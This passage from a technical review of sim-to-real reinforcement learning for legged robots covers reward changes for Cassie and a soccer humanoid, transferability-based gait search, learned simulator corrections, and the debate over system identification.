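where ω is the pelvis's turning speed in radians per second and the velocity term rewards the robot for matching its commanded speed. Shaking at 1 radian per second cuts the first half of the reward from 0.5 to 0.18.

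When the team simply continued training the old policy with this reward and a commanded speed of zero, the robot learned to stand still. That is the best answer to the new reward, since a motionless robot has a steady pelvis and the right speed. To keep the stepping, Xie and colleagues recorded 3,000 examples of what the old policy would do in various states. They then trained a new policy to maximize

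return − w × (difference from the old policy's commands),

where w sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one. The new policy stepped in place with a much steadier pelvis, both in simulation and on the robot.

The method lets an engineer write a new reward for each fault found on hardware instead of adding another penalty to a growing sum. In a later round, the team rewarded only low joint accelerations, and the real robot's feet landed more softly and quietly. In another, they penalized lifting a foot less than 20 cm, which roughly doubled step height. The engineer still has to choose w, because too small a value would make the robot stand still again.

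The real Cassie also stepped more unevenly than the team had seen in simulation, and they did not find the cause. Unlike the shaking, this fault suggests a difference between the simulator and the robot, but the robot could still walk.

### Broken knees and forward falls

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained the Robotis OP3, a 51 cm humanoid, to play one-on-one soccer. Fast gaits and kicks broke the gears in its knees when the feet hit the ground or the ball. The team added a penalty for peaks above 5 newton-metres in the knee load calculated by MuJoCo.

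The simulated motor could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so a load above 5 probably means an impact. An ordinary penalty on motor torque would largely miss such impacts. The new penalty depends on the simulated contact forces, so it will understate the load on the gears if the simulated floor is softer than the real one.

The robot also learned to lean forward, which made its gait faster. On hardware, the lean often made it fall on its front, so the team added a reward for keeping the body within 11.5 degrees of upright.

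The lean is more likely than the knee damage to have been a physics exploit, because it worked in simulation but not on the robot. It might also have been a physically valid gait with little margin for error. The simulated motors delivered exactly the torque commanded, whereas the real robot's behaviour depended strongly on its battery charge. Weaker motors could therefore explain the falls, but Haarnoja and colleagues do not trace the falls to a particular error.

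With both reward terms, the robots rarely broke their knee gears. The team also fitted the motor model by driving a motor with a known load. In simulation, they randomized friction, sensor position, delay and added mass, and pushed the robot at random. Without the randomization and pushes, the real robots fell every step or two. The team also changed the hardware by adding bumpers and spreading the load on the hip joints.

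The finished policy walked at 0.57 m/s on the robot and 0.51 m/s in simulation. In a test of getting up and scoring, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on the robot and 35 of 50 in simulation, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Learning where the simulator is accurate

An engineer can also leave the reward and the simulator unchanged and use robot runs to learn which simulated motions to trust. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) call this the transferability approach in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. They tested it on a small quadruped with eight joints. Two parameters set the robot's gait, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

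When the team chose the gait using only simulation, the best one covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot. They attribute the gap mainly to inaccurate simulation of contact, especially slipping, and to the sensitivity of unstable gaits to small errors.

With only two numbers to vary, they could map all the possible gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and the same number in simulation. The simulated map had four main regions of high scores, while the real one seemed to have only one. The two maps agreed on a small region of gaits that covered more than 900 mm in both. The team's method tries to find such a region with far fewer robot runs:

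1. An evolutionary search in simulation keeps a population of 40 gaits and improves it over 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the others. The program measures the mismatch between its real and simulated paths.
3. From these trials, the program predicts the mismatch of every other gait. The prediction uses three features of the simulated motion: the distance covered, the average body height and the final heading.
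4. The search favours gaits with both a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, the engineer sets a limit on the predicted mismatch and takes the highest-scoring gait within it.

The prediction is an average of the measured mismatches that gives more weight to similar gaits. Suppose the robot has tried one gait with a mismatch of 0.1 and another with a mismatch of 0.9, and a new gait is twice as far from the second as from the first. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, the predicted mismatch is

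(1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) / 1.25 = 0.26.

Mouret and colleagues argue that the mismatch between simulation and hardware is easier to learn than the robot's actual performance. Predicting how far a gait will carry a robot amounts to building a new simulator from a few trials, while a simple rule, such as rejecting any gait in which the body bounces unrealistically high, may be enough to predict that a gait will fail.

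The search needed about ten robot trials, and its gaits performed similarly in simulation and on hardware. They also went farther on the robot than gaits from the team's four other procedures, which included optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials and adjusting the best simulated gait with ten steps of local search on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports a gait from the same approach that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality.

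The drawback is that the search avoids motions that the simulator models badly, even if the robot could perform them well. Highly dynamic gaits are the most likely to be avoided. The search did not find the robot's best gait, which covered about 1,500 mm.

Ten trials is a small number even for this kind of research. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) uses "micro-data" to mean learning within about 20 trials or a few minutes. At the other extreme, it cites a grasping project that collected about 800,000 grasps over two months with 6 to 14 robot arms.

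The same idea could help choose reward weights. An engineer would train a policy for each weight setting, try a few on the robot and predict the mismatch for the rest from features such as stepping frequency or body height. But each setting would need its own training run, so the engineer could test perhaps dozens of settings, compared with the thousands of gaits in the gait search. Mouret and colleagues' experiments varied the gait directly and did not involve reward weights.

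### A correction added to each command

Other methods use the robot data to change the simulator. Some refit the randomization ranges to hardware trials, as two of the methods in Ma and colleagues' Go1 comparison did. Gao and colleagues instead train a network to correct the simulated robot's response to commands:

1. They train a policy in Isaac Gym to copy human movements, run it on the real G1 and record the motion.
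2. They replay the recorded commands in simulation. The network, which they call a delta action model, adds a correction to each command. Its reward is higher the closer the simulated robot stays to the recording.
3. They freeze this network and train the policy further in the corrected simulator, with the original reward weights.
4. They run the policy on the robot without the network, since the real joints need no correction.

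For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the robot may be able to jump in simulation but not in reality. The network then learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. Further training must then produce a motion that works with weaker legs. This network receives the state of the whole robot, whereas the Unsupervised Actuator Net described earlier corrects each joint from that joint's own history.

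Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but the fast movements overheated the motors during recording and two G1s broke. The team therefore used 100 clips to correct only the four ankle joints, which they chose because the linkages there are difficult to simulate.

They compared the policy before and after the further training on two movements. The network had seen data from the kick but not from the basketball celebration:

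| Movement | Error measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | Position in the room | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm |
| Kick | Position relative to the body | 43.5 mm | 40.1 mm |
| Celebration | Position in the room | 159 mm | 112 mm |
| Celebration | Position relative to the body | 55.3 mm | 47.5 mm |

The improvement on the celebration suggests that the network learned something general about the ankles. But this hardware comparison did not include a policy given the same extra training without the correction, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

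The team's tests between simulators are better evidence that the correction itself works. For one-second replays of motion from Isaac Sim, fitting the mass, centre of mass and controller gains reduced the position error only from 80.8 to 77.6 mm, while the correction network reduced it to 37.9 mm. No values of those parameters could reproduce most of the difference between the two simulators.

The method adds more weights to tune, because the network's reward is also a weighted sum. One term penalizes large corrections. In simulated tests, the replays became more accurate as that term's weight rose to 0.1, and less accurate above that. The correction acts only through the joints, so if the simulated floor gives a false push, the network can make the ankles counteract the push but can't remove it.

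### A learned simulator for one load or floor

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the physics engine during the final stage of training. They wanted the TRON 1, a 19 kg biped with pointed feet, to walk with a 15 kg load and, separately, on an oily plastic sheet. The original policy had trained with loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients of at least 0.4.

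While that policy trains, a neural network learns to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. The team then collects about 30 minutes of data on the real robot in the new condition and trains the network further on that data. Finally, they continue training the policy, using the network as the simulator.

The robot data comes from 20 policies, mostly saved earlier in training. This variety matters because a network can badly overrate motions missing from its training data. In one simulated test, a network trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately. With the amount of data held constant, raising the number of policies from 1 to 320 increased the final policy's normalized return from 0.15 to 0.90. This suggests that a recording of one failed run would be a poor basis for a learned simulator.

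A learned simulator also gives the policy new errors to exploit. Dai and colleagues keep the original reward weights but add a penalty for uncertainty. The network has several outputs that predict the same next state, and the penalty grows when they disagree. The weight of this penalty strongly affected the results on a slippery simulated floor:

| Uncertainty weight | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
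|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| −1 | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| −10 | 83.4% | 60.4% |

On the robot, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. This is good evidence of an improvement, but with so few trials, the true success rate with the load could be from about 28% to 99%.

The team compared their method with the alternatives only in simulation, using MuJoCo in place of the real robot:

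| Method | Success with the load | Success at a friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization and an estimate of the physics from recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| Fitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned simulator | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomization stayed stable, but it walked in a deep crouch on its knees, which the team counted as failure. Fitting the parameters worked well for the load but gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25, so the next policy trained on a floor with far too much grip. The friction estimate may have been wrong because friction affects the motion only when a foot slides or comes close to sliding. While the feet hold, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9 produce the same recorded motion.

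The robot cannot measure some of the quantities that the reward uses, such as foot forces. A separate part of the network predicts them, and the team trained that part only in simulation. Penalties on those forces can therefore still carry an error from the original physics engine, even though the team trained the rest of the simulator on data from the robot.

### Old weights in a corrected simulator

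Gao et al. and Dai et al. both keep the task and penalty weights they chose before correcting the simulator. Keeping the weights fixed makes it easier to attribute an improvement to the new physics, but those weights may no longer be the best.

In the earlier example with a target speed of 1 m/s, a penalty weight of 1.0 slowed the robot to 0.76 m/s. Suppose the engineer had chosen that weight to suppress a vibrating gait. Once the corrected simulator no longer rewards vibration, the penalty only slows the robot.

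Correcting the simulator can also make a penalty too heavy by raising the effort of normal walking. If a joint needs 20 newton-metres instead of 15 to support the corrected robot model, its squared-torque penalty rises by 78%. The policy might respond by crouching less or taking shorter steps, even though the weights are unchanged.

A sensible order is to retrain with the old weights first, test the result on the robot, and then lower the penalties that compensated for the simulator's fault, one at a time. A penalty on knee impacts should stay, because impacts can still damage the real gears after the simulator's contact physics improves.

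### When direct transfer keeps failing

Sometimes a policy that solves the task in simulation never solves it on the robot, and no simulator settings closely match reality. For such cases, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* using the simulator to learn how to explore rather than how to do the task. They train a set of policies that try many different motions, run these on the robot, and use the resulting data to learn the task under real physics.

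Exploring usually needs less precision than solving the task. A robot arm has to hit a puck at the right angle and speed to send it to a target, but almost any contact provides useful data about how the puck slides. On a real arm, this method solved a puck-pushing task in all six trials, while direct transfer solved it in none.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove, for a restricted class of problems, that exploration policies can help a robot learn efficiently even when the simulator is too inaccurate for direct transfer. The final policy learns from real motion, so a false simulated force can't increase its reward. Walking robots fall while exploring, though, and a fall does much more harm than a badly pushed puck.

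### Accurate physics or easier learning

Roboticists disagree about how much effort to put into matching the simulator to the robot. Some think careful system identification removes the need for many penalties. The best support in the cases so far comes from Bjelonic and colleagues, who used a four-term reward after fitting the simulated joints. Without a comparison with a longer reward, however, the claim remains an inference.

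The results from Cassie and the soccer robot suggest a limit to that view. Xie and colleagues' simulator included measured sensor noise and delays and reproduced the shaking pelvis, but they still had to change the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues fitted their simulated motors to the real ones and still needed a penalty to protect the knees. Identification can remove the need for penalties that compensate for wrong physics, but not for those that stand in for wear, noise or damage, unless the simulator models these effects and the reward counts them.

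Morgenstein and colleagues argue that matching the robot too early can make learning harder. They base this partly on the scaling argument described earlier, that a large humanoid's stiff joints turn random exploration into bursts of full torque. They also describe "simulator lock-in", in which a team that has spent months fitting one simulator to its robot cannot easily move to another because the fitted values may not carry over. That simulator's limits then restrict what the team can try.

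Their alternative separates learning a movement from making it work on the robot. For Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, the first stage runs in Isaac Lab with soft joint control and no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. While the policy learns to walk, a second network learns to predict the robot's next joint angles, body positions and foot contacts. In the second stage, a new policy trains in the carefully fitted MuJoCo model and earns reward for following those predictions.

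The new policy copies the predicted motion rather than the commands. The joint angles of a step describe the same motion in both simulators, but the same commands would produce much larger torques in the MuJoCo model, whose joints are stiffer.

This arrangement would also change where the engineer sets the weights. Torque penalties mean little physically in the first stage, where the motors have no limits, so the weights that protect the hardware belong in the second stage. If the first policy relies on more torque than Apollo's motors can produce, the second policy has to give up some accuracy in imitating it to stay within the simulated motors' limits.

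Morgenstein and colleagues report that the method produced policies that ran on Apollo without further training. They give no hardware success rates and no comparison with a policy trained directly in the MuJoCo model. The case study therefore shows that training can start with loose physics, but they only argue, and do not demonstrate, that this makes learning easier. Their account of the drawbacks of lock-in also comes from their experience as developers, not from measurements.

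Gao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both randomize the physics in their first stage of training, so the claim that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice is overstated. However, the TRON 1's crouching supports the complaint that very wide randomization ranges produce overcautious policies. Morgenstein and colleagues also still depend on system identification, because their second stage transfers to Apollo only after extensive fitting of the MuJoCo model.
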